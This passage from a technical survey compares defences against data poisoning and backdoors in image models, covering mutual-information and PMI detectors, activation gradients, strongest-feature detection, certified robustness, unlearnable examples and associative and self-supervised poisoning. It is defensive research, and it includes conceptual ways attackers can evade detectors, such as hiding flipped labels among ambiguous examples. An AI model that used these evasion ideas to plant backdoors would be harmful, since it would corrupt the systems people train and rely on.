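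The 100:1 imbalance lowers the entropy of the labels from 2.30 to 0.47 nats, so the mutual information between image and label can't exceed 0.47. With an ideal PMI score, a correctly labelled image in class 0 can score at most log(1/0.92), or 0.09 nats, while one from a small class can score 4.69. A defender who ranked the whole dataset by PMI and removed the lowest scores would start removing clean class-0 images long before clean images from the small classes. Ranking within each class would avoid this.

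### The same detector in different papers

Results for the same detector can vary widely between papers. The table gives TPR / FPR in percent for BadNets on CIFAR-10, with balanced classes before poisoning. All three papers used ResNet-18 or a close variant.

| Detector | What it looks for | Lin and colleagues, rate not stated | Zhang and colleagues, 5% | Yuan and colleagues, 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
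| Activation clustering | An unusually small cluster within a class | 97.8 / 2.8 | 96.8 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Spectral signatures | Outliers among a class's features | 93.1 / 5.6 | 70.8 / 2.4 | 16.8 / 1.3 |
| Beatrix | Unusual correlations between features | not tested | 56.6 / 5.0 | 87.2 / 9.0 |
| STRIP | Predictions that stay certain when the image is altered | 98.5 / 10.3 | not tested | 90.2 / 10.2 |
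| ASSET | Examples that react differently when training raises their loss | 89.9 / 17.8 | not tested | 3.2 / 47.7 |

Activation clustering probably failed in the last column because the poisoning rate was high, as Yuan and colleagues also suspect. At 10%, about half the images in the target class carry the trigger, so neither cluster is unusually small. But the method's TPR was also almost zero at 0.5%, so it seems to work only when the poisoned share of a class is neither very small nor close to half.

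ASSET's poor result is harder to explain. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it did badly because their network differed from the one its developers used, but Lin and colleagues used the same type of network as Yuan and colleagues and got a TPR of 90%. Differences in the trigger, the training or the settings could all play a part. We therefore learn little by comparing a new detector's results with numbers copied from another paper. A fair comparison has to run every method on the same poisoned data.

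### Activation gradients

Yuan and colleagues propose a detector that uses activation gradients. For each example, it calculates how small changes in a hidden layer's output would affect the network's score for the example's label. The resulting vector points in the direction that would increase the score fastest. A backdoored network assigns the same label to a horse image with the trigger and a real class-0 image, but their vectors tend to point in different directions.

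The method has three steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data. In each class, measure the angle between every example's gradient and that of a verified clean image.
2. Find the target class by looking for a class whose angles are unusually spread out.
3. In that class, find the image whose gradient is furthest from the clean one. Remove images whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as this distant one, and repeat.

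On CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues' method had an average true positive rate (TPR) of 96.7% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.17% over twelve attacks. On Tiny ImageNet, the averages over eight attacks were 99.9% and 0.14%. The next-highest TPR on CIFAR-10 was 76.8%, from a method that wrongly flagged 32% of the clean images. The main tests used high poisoning rates, 10% for dirty-label attacks and 5% for clean-label ones. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, Yuan and colleagues report a TPR of around 90% under most attacks. Their method used ten clean images per class in the main tests, and its TPR was often above 90% with just one.

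The low FPR matters most when poison is rare. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.17%, about 73% of the flags would be correct at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. With RPP's FPR of 5.9%, 7% would be correct. This calculation assumes that the average FPR from the main tests also holds at this lower poisoning rate.

### Making the backdoor easier to see

Zhang and colleagues kept existing detectors but changed how the defender trains the network those detectors examine. They measured how strongly each neuron reacted to a trigger by averaging the change in its output when the trigger was added to an image. Across different attacks and poisoning rates, the reaction of the two most sensitive neurons had a correlation of 0.71 with the detectors' AUC, so the poison tended to be easier to find when the network reacted more strongly to the trigger.

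A defender can't add more poison or a stronger trigger, but can use a training method that strengthens the reaction. Ordinary training looks for weights θ with a low loss L. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change ε:

min over θ of [max over ‖ε‖ ≤ 0.1 of L(θ + ε)]

Zhang and colleagues found that this made the neurons most sensitive to the trigger respond more strongly and could make the others respond less. It also made clean images of the same class more varied, so they rescaled the features to give less weight to directions in which clean images differ a lot.

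On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data poisoned, the average true positive rate of five detectors over ten attacks rose by 34 percentage points. Half of this gain came from Beatrix, which went from 14% to 99%. The other four gained an average of 22 points. SCAn, which looks for classes whose features form two groups, gained only 3 because it already detected most of the poisoned samples.

The change didn't always help. On BadNets, the TPR of activation clustering fell slightly and its FPR rose from 0.1% to 13.3%. The method also used 250 clean images per class, 25 times as many as in the main activation-gradient tests.

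The gains continued at lower poisoning rates, but at 0.1% the average TPR didn't exceed 60%. The attacks succeeded only 31.8% of the time on average at 0.1% poisoning, which means many of the missed examples belonged to attacks that worked poorly. An attack that works with very few poisoned examples, such as Narcissus, would be a harder test.

Sharpness-aware training may not help a detector based on PMI. If the training pulls triggered images into a tighter cluster, more of them will get the highest possible nearest-neighbour score for their class, and a defender who looks for low scores will miss more of them. This is an inference from how the score works, and nobody seems to have tested it.

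### A fair test for mutual information

The three comparisons cover 18 different detectors, and none of them estimates mutual information. Yang and Weng's MNIST results don't fill this gap, because they concern randomly flipped labels and include no true or false positive rates.

The nearest substitute is Anti-Backdoor Learning, because on balanced data the low-loss examples it flags also have the highest pointwise V-information. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, it found more than 80% of the poisoned images in four of the twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, but less than 1% in three others. They explain that a network takes longer to learn triggers that vary from image to image, so the loss on those images doesn't fall early. A detector that looked for unusually high PMI under a briefly trained network would probably fail on the same attacks.

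A fair test of a mutual information detector would start with the attacks already used to test other detectors, including a patch, a blended pattern and a clean-label attack such as Narcissus. It should also cover random label flips, where the derivation predicts the best results, and a dataset with no attack, to show how many clean examples the detector flags.

The most important baseline ranks examples by held-out loss. The test should focus on mutual information scores that could rank them differently, such as nearest-neighbour PMI or the output of a trained critic. The score and the baseline should use the same features and the same clean images. If the score doesn't find more poison than the loss at the same false positive rate, estimating mutual information has not improved detection.

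Tests should include poisoning rates of 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%. At 0.1%, a dataset of 50,000 has only 50 poisoned examples, and a true positive rate of 90% would have a standard error of about four percentage points, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment with different sets of poisoned images. They should also retrain the model after filtering and report how many poisoned examples remain, since the true positive rate alone doesn't show whether the backdoor survives.

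Finally, the attacker should know the defence, including the score and how the defender sets the threshold, and be free to adapt the attack as long as the backdoor still works. Lin and colleagues tested RPP against two such attackers. RPP found 99.7% and 90.0% of their poisoned images on balanced data, but only 46.5% and 59.7% at an imbalance of 200:1.

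## Assumptions the approach needs and poisons that violate them

An attacker who knows a defence can look for an assumption it relies on and design the poison to break it. Detectors that use the dependence between input and label rely on some or all of these five assumptions:

1. The content of an example nearly determines its label.
2. The reference distribution is clean, or the poisoned examples are a small minority.
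3. The features keep the evidence of poisoning.
4. The link between trigger and label differs from the natural links in the data.
5. The estimation error is smaller than the signal.

### Ambiguous and rare examples

An honest example can score like a poisoned one if its content leaves doubt about the label. For example, a set of film reviews might be labelled half positive and half negative, with 10% of the reviews lukewarm. If annotators label 80% of the lukewarm reviews positive and 20% negative, the negative ones have a PMI of log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. A threshold at zero would then flag these reviews, which make up 2% of the dataset, although nobody made a mistake.

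An attacker can hide flipped labels among lukewarm reviews. Relabelling an eighth of the positive lukewarm reviews as negative poisons 1% of the dataset. All the lukewarm reviews labelled negative then score about −0.5, so no threshold separates the flipped labels from the original ones.

Rare examples can also cause false alarms, even when their labels are clearly correct. The only photograph of a hairless cat in a set of 50,000 images may have mostly dogs as neighbours. If the third-nearest cat is the 300th-nearest image overall, the photograph gets a nearest-neighbour score of −2.48, the same as the mislabelled 7 in the earlier example. Deleting such images can hurt a network's performance on new data because, as Khaddaj and colleagues note, many of the features it needs to do well there occur in only a few training examples.

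### Poison that dominates its neighbourhood

With ten classes, random label flips defeat an ideal PMI score only when 90% of the labels are wrong. A targeted attack needs far fewer wrong labels. Suppose a dataset of 50,000 images in ten equally common classes contains 80 pictures of fire engines, all labelled "lorry", and an attacker relabels 50 of them as "car". This poisons only 0.1% of the dataset, but 62.5% of the fire engines now have the wrong label. The wrong labels have a PMI of 1.83 and the correct ones 1.32, so a defender who removed the pictures with the lower scores would remove the correctly labelled ones.

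The poison therefore has to be a minority among similar examples, and a low overall poisoning rate doesn't guarantee this. A clean reference would expose the wrong labels only if it contained enough fire engines to show their normal label.

### Evidence that is lost or too weak

Features that discard the trigger are better for finding wrong labels, but finding a clean-label backdoor by comparing inputs with clean data requires features that keep it. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which details are safe to discard.

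An attacker can also reduce the signal by using less poison. *Narcissus* poisons 25 images in a balanced set of 50,000. At that rate, the mutual information between trigger and label is only 0.0012 nats, about a tenth of the nearest-neighbour estimator's largest error on compressed CIFAR-10 features. Scoring examples individually can give a larger signal, but not for this attack, because its labels match the images' content.

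### An honest mark that behaves like a trigger

Natural data can contain correlations between a feature and a label that look just like a backdoor. Suppose a hospital group collects 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 1,000 come from a specialist clinic whose machine prints a small mark in the corner. Pneumonia appears in 900 of the clinic's X-rays and in 900 of the other 9,000. These numbers are invented, but hospitals do differ in their patients and equipment.

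Pneumonia is five times as common among the marked X-rays as in the whole dataset, so the PMI between the mark and the diagnosis is log 5, or 1.61. Their mutual information is 0.146 nats, about three quarters of the value for the dirty-label backdoor at a 10% poisoning rate. But every label is correct. If the picture of the lungs determines the diagnosis, the mark adds no information about it, so I(B;Y|S) = 0, as in a clean-label backdoor. A defender who deleted the marked X-rays labelled "pneumonia" would lose half of the pneumonia cases.

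If the network learns to rely on the mark, someone who adds it to an X-ray of healthy lungs may get a diagnosis of pneumonia. The counts would be the same if an attacker had added the mark to the training data on purpose.

### Why the data alone can't settle the question

Because of this difficulty, Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature without assumptions about the data. Robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data, offers guarantees against bad examples. These guarantees typically require the clean examples to follow a known kind of distribution, such as one close to a Gaussian, and nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

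Besides the hats and antlers described earlier, they give the example of a tennis ball. "Tennis ball" is an ImageNet class, and adding a tennis ball to another picture can make a normally trained network classify that picture as "tennis ball".

Khaddaj and colleagues identify four kinds of assumption in existing defences.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
| --- | --- |
| Poisoned and clean examples separate in a network's features | An attacker who knows the defence can design poison that mixes with the clean examples |
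| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small size | A hat is large and looks natural |
| Poisoned examples don't help accuracy on clean ones | Correctly labelled poisoned images can help |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features are rare |

### The strongest feature

Since a defender can't avoid making an assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one that is tied to the attack's success: the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input. Let g(k) be the average output of a network on examples with the feature when exactly k of its training examples have it. The output here is the margin by which the network favours an example's given label. The feature's strength is the effect of one more such training example:

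s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature is strong if adding a few more images that contain it quickly improves the network's accuracy on such images. A rare dog breed is a strong feature, while "sky" and "grass" are weak ones. The assumption is that when a chosen share of the triggered images, such as half, is in the training set, the trigger is stronger by some margin than every other feature that occurs equally often.

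They justify this in two ways. First, a network gives the target label to triggered inputs only after it has trained on triggered examples, so g must rise steeply somewhere. Second, if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one. But these arguments don't show that the steep rise happens at the chosen share, or that natural features are weaker. The rare dog breed suggests that honest examples could cause false alarms.

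Strength also differs from mutual information because it depends on what a network learns. The clinic's mark and a bright patch could have the same mutual information with the label, but the patch would be stronger if the network learned it from fewer examples.

To find the strongest feature without knowing the trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues use these steps:

1. Train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the suspect dataset.
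2. For each example, fit a linear formula that predicts the networks' output on it from which other examples were in the training half. The weights show how much each training example helps with this one.
3. Search for a group of examples that help each other unusually strongly.
4. Give each example a score based on how often it appears in the groups found, and remove the highest-scoring examples.

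The best group is provably the exact set of triggered images if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than other features, the linear formulas are accurate, and the defender knows how many triggered images there are. In practice the defender doesn't know this number, and even a simplified version of the exact search took several days with commercial software. The method therefore uses an approximate search, which starts with a random group and swaps members while this improves the total. The search is run 1,000 times for each of several group sizes.

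The detector was tested on CIFAR-10 in eight settings, with dirty-label and clean-label attacks that poisoned 1.5% to 10% of the data. The highest-scoring 10% of the images, or 20% in one setting, were removed before retraining. Accuracy on test images with the trigger rose to between 83% and 85%, from as low as 11% without a defence. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. When only 1.5% of the images were poisoned, at least 85% of those removed were clean, so the flags don't reliably identify the images an attacker altered.

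A rival method, which assumes that poison doesn't help accuracy on clean data, did better than the strongest-feature detector in six of the eight settings and kept more clean accuracy in all eight. It did worse in the two where the attacker added a plain trigger to correctly labelled images. In one of these, it reached 71% accuracy on triggered images, compared with 85% for the strongest-feature detector.

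The strongest-feature assumption failed in one setting, a dirty-label attack with 5% poison. Networks trained on 50% of the data saw enough triggered images to learn the backdoor, so adding another changed almost nothing and the trigger's measured strength was near zero. Training on 30% of the data fixed this. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which images had the trigger, but a defender would have to guess how much of the data to train on.

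### A proof that effective poisoning is detectable

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, from January 2025, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that any effective poisoning attack can be detected by a test that compares the suspect dataset with one known to be clean.

For a given input, the test computes a p-value for every label under each dataset. The p-value is the share of examples that fit their own labels no better than the input fits the label in question. A label is plausible if its p-value is above a threshold ε. The test flags the input if no label is plausible under both datasets.

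Suppose a horse image with the trigger has p-values of 0.90 for "horse" and 0.01 for "aeroplane" under the clean dataset, and 0.01 and 0.90 under the poisoned dataset. With ε = 0.05, the only plausible label is "horse" under the clean dataset and "aeroplane" under the poisoned one, so the test flags the image. A horse image without the trigger passes because "horse" is plausible under both.

If both datasets are clean and independent, the probability of a flag is at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or about 10% at ε = 0.05. The paper calls an attack effective on an input if the target label is implausible under the clean dataset and is the only plausible label under the poisoned one. An effective attack therefore triggers the test by definition, and the proof adds only that such a disagreement would rarely happen by chance.

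The experiments tested new inputs to a trained network, so their error rates don't show how well the test would filter a training set. At a 1% poisoning rate and ε = 0.05, the test missed 1.4% of the triggered images on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the clean ones. On the German traffic signs, it missed 1.7% and wrongly flagged 0%. At the lowest poisoning rate, the attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 69% of the time, but the test missed 48% of the triggered images. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs on which the attack doesn't meet the paper's definition.

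The paper also tested Witches' Brew, which makes small changes to training images so that the network misclassifies one particular unaltered image. Across 100 pairs of clean and poisoned networks, the attack succeeded 35% of the time. The test missed 9% of the attacks and had a false positive rate of 3%.

In the main experiments, the clean reference was the same training set before poisoning. A defender who had that clean set could find the altered files by comparing the two versions directly. The test would be more useful if it also worked with a smaller or separate clean sample.

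The two results are compatible because they assume the defender has different information. Khaddaj and colleagues consider a defender who has only the suspect dataset and makes no assumptions about it. The 2025 proof assumes the defender has clean data, and it defines an attack as effective only if its result differs from what the clean data would produce.

If hats have no special link to cats in the clean data, a dog in a hat is a "dog" under the clean dataset and a "cat" under the poisoned one, so the test can flag it. The tennis ball has the same effect under both datasets, so the test doesn't flag it, and by the paper's definition it isn't an effective attack. For the marked X-rays, the result depends on where the clean data come from, because the clean data determine which links count as natural. Clean data from the same hospitals contain the same link, so the test would probably not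 flag it. With clean data from elsewhere, a marked X-ray of healthy lungs could get a different label under each dataset, and the test could flag it even though nobody attacked anything.

### Unlearnable examples

Unlearnable examples violate the second assumption because they leave no clean majority. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* estimates the mutual information between clean and perturbed features. The table lists some of these estimates alongside the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on each version of CIFAR-10.

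| Perturbation | Estimated mutual information | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.712 | 94.5% |
| Random noise | 0.675 | 94.1% |
| Error-minimising noise | 0.640 | 24.2% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 0.609 | 11.3% |
| Autoregressive noise | 0.562 | 17.4% |
| MI-UE, the paper's own method | 0.497 | 10.0% |

Perturbations that lower mutual information more generally lower accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.78 between the two drops across all the perturbations. The relationship isn't exact, since autoregressive noise has lower mutual information than transferable unlearnable examples but does less damage. The estimates are also close together. Harmless random noise lowered the estimate by 0.038, and error-minimising noise, which ruined the network, lowered it by only another 0.035.

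This quantity compares two versions of the same image and doesn't involve the label, so it differs from the mutual information between input and label. In the ideal calculation, I(X;Y) doesn't fall and every example has a normal PMI.

The images also retain their useful content. JPEG compression removes fine detail, and a network trained on compressed MI-UE images reached 85% accuracy, compared with 87% for one trained on compressed clean images. The perturbations also affect simple models less. One reduced ResNet-18 to 11% accuracy but left a two-layer network at 56%, the same as on clean data.

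A defender who has only the perturbed images can't compute the paper's measure, which requires the clean originals. The defender can still notice the attack easily, because accuracy on a few clean test images will be very low, but can't repair the dataset by filtering out examples.

### Associative poisoning

Some poisons have no wrong label, no trigger and no altered image. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes an attack on image-generating models. The attacker changes how often two features occur together in the training data while keeping the frequency of each feature the same.

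Suppose half of 100 portraits show a smile and half show glasses, with 25 portraits for each combination. The attacker replaces 10 smile-only portraits with portraits that have both features, and 10 glasses-only portraits with portraits that have neither.

| Number of portraits | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smile and glasses | 25 | 35 |
| Smile only | 25 | 15 |
| Glasses only | 25 | 15 |
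| Neither | 25 | 35 |

Half the portraits still show a smile and half still show glasses, but the mutual information between the two features has risen from zero to 0.082 nats. The replacements can be real photographs, so a defender would find nothing wrong with any of them.

Mohus and colleagues trained two kinds of image generator on photographs of celebrities and one of them on photographs of food. The attack raised the mutual information between two features of the generated images in five of six tests. In one, the mutual information between an open mouth and lipstick rose from 0.008 to 0.119 nats. In the other test, the two features were negatively associated at first, and the attack weakened that association. The frequency of each feature did not change significantly, and image quality stayed about the same. However, the attack needs a lot of poison. In the test that varied the amount,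 the effect was statistically significant only when the attacker controlled more than 10% of the data, and the strongest version of one attack replaced 58% of it.

Mohus and colleagues argue that to detect the attack, a defender would have to know the clean joint frequencies of every pair of features. They consider this unrealistic because the number of pairs grows quickly and the attacker can choose features that nobody has labelled. They conclude that no existing defence is equipped to counter the attack. The number of pairs seems the smaller problem, since 40 features form only 780 pairs, which a computer can easily count. Knowing the clean frequencies and which features to count is harder.

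If a defender had both, mutual information between features would be a natural way to detect the attack. It would show that a link had changed, but not which photographs the attacker had added. A change could also have a harmless cause, such as a new source of photographs.

### Backdoors in unlabelled data

Self-supervised learning uses no labels, so a defender can't compute the loss on a given label, the PMI between an input and its label, or I(X;Y). *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor in unlabeled data without knowing any labels.

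The attacker's difficulty is choosing which images get the trigger. If they come from many classes, nothing in the training data links the trigger with any one of them. One solution is to group similar images with a clustering algorithm and poison one group, but this was unreliable. In two runs the paper compares, 87% and 45% of the group came from a single class, while a random selection from CIFAR-10 would give about 10%.

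The paper's other method chooses images by a mutual information principle. Let S equal 1 if an image gets the trigger and 0 otherwise. The aim is to maximise

I(X;S) = H(X) − H(X|S)

Taken literally, this principle doesn't distinguish between two sets of the same size. The image determines whether it is in the set, so I(X;S) equals H(S), which depends only on how many images the attacker selects. In practice, the paper selects images using an approximation based on InfoNCE, which favours a set whose images have features similar to each other and different from the rest. Such images are likely to belong to one class, and a network can easily learn what they have in common. The paper reports that both methods worked much better than random selection with several kinds of self-supervised learning.

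A defender could cluster the images and use the clusters in place of labels. But if the features used for clustering respond to the trigger, the triggered images may form their own cluster and look normal within it. The defender could also look for patterns that occur only in similar images, but some natural patterns, such as zebra stripes, also fit that description.

### Guaranteeing a prediction without finding the poison

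A defender can also leave the poison in the dataset and limit its effect. Rose and Oprea (2026) do this in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* by training many networks on small random samples of the data and combining their votes on each input.

Suppose each network trains on 100 examples drawn at random from 60,000, and an attacker has altered 150 of the 60,000. About 22% of the samples contain an altered example, so the attacker can change at most that share of the votes. If 80% of the networks vote for "3" and 15% for "8", "3" would still win by at least 58% to 37% without the attacker's changes, so the prediction is safe. If the attacker had altered 300 examples, 39% of the samples would contain one, and the prediction would no longer be guaranteed.

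Rose and Oprea also add random noise to the images and, in some tests, to the labels, which makes an altered example harder to distinguish from the original. To work out how much the votes can change, they use f-divergences, a family of measures of how far one distribution ν′ is from another, ν:

D_f(ν′‖ν) = E_ν[f(ν′/ν)]

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Mutual information is a divergence of this kind, with f(t) = t log t. Rose and Oprea instead compare random training samples from the original dataset with those from an altered one. Their method limits this divergence and checks whether any vote shares within the limit would change the winner.

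The resulting certificate guarantees, up to a small statistical error in estimating the votes, that one prediction stays the same whatever the attacker does within a stated budget. The budget limits how many training examples the attacker can alter, how much each one can change, whether the labels can change, and how large the trigger on the test input can be. The certificate doesn't cover attackers who add or delete examples.

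Rose and Oprea tested a clean-label backdoor on a version of MNIST with only the digits 1 and 7. When the attacker could alter 2% of the training images, the method classified more than 45% of the test images correctly with a certificate. For an earlier method that trains on the full dataset with noise, this share fell to a trivial level once the attacker could alter more than 0.5% of the training images. The attacker could change each image by at most 1 in L2 norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is enough to turn one black pixel white, but adding a white 3-by-3 patch to a black background requires a change of 3.

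A certificate doesn't flag examples or show whether an attack took place. But the method doesn't have to distinguish a trigger from a natural feature, so it avoids the problem that Khaddaj and colleagues describe.

This takes more computing time and lowers accuracy. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 networks for each MNIST ensemble. Accuracy falls because small samples contain few rare examples, and heavy noise hides the content as well as the poison. The certificate also holds only if the attacker stays within the assumed budget. Unlearnable examples exceed that budget by design, because they alter the whole training set.
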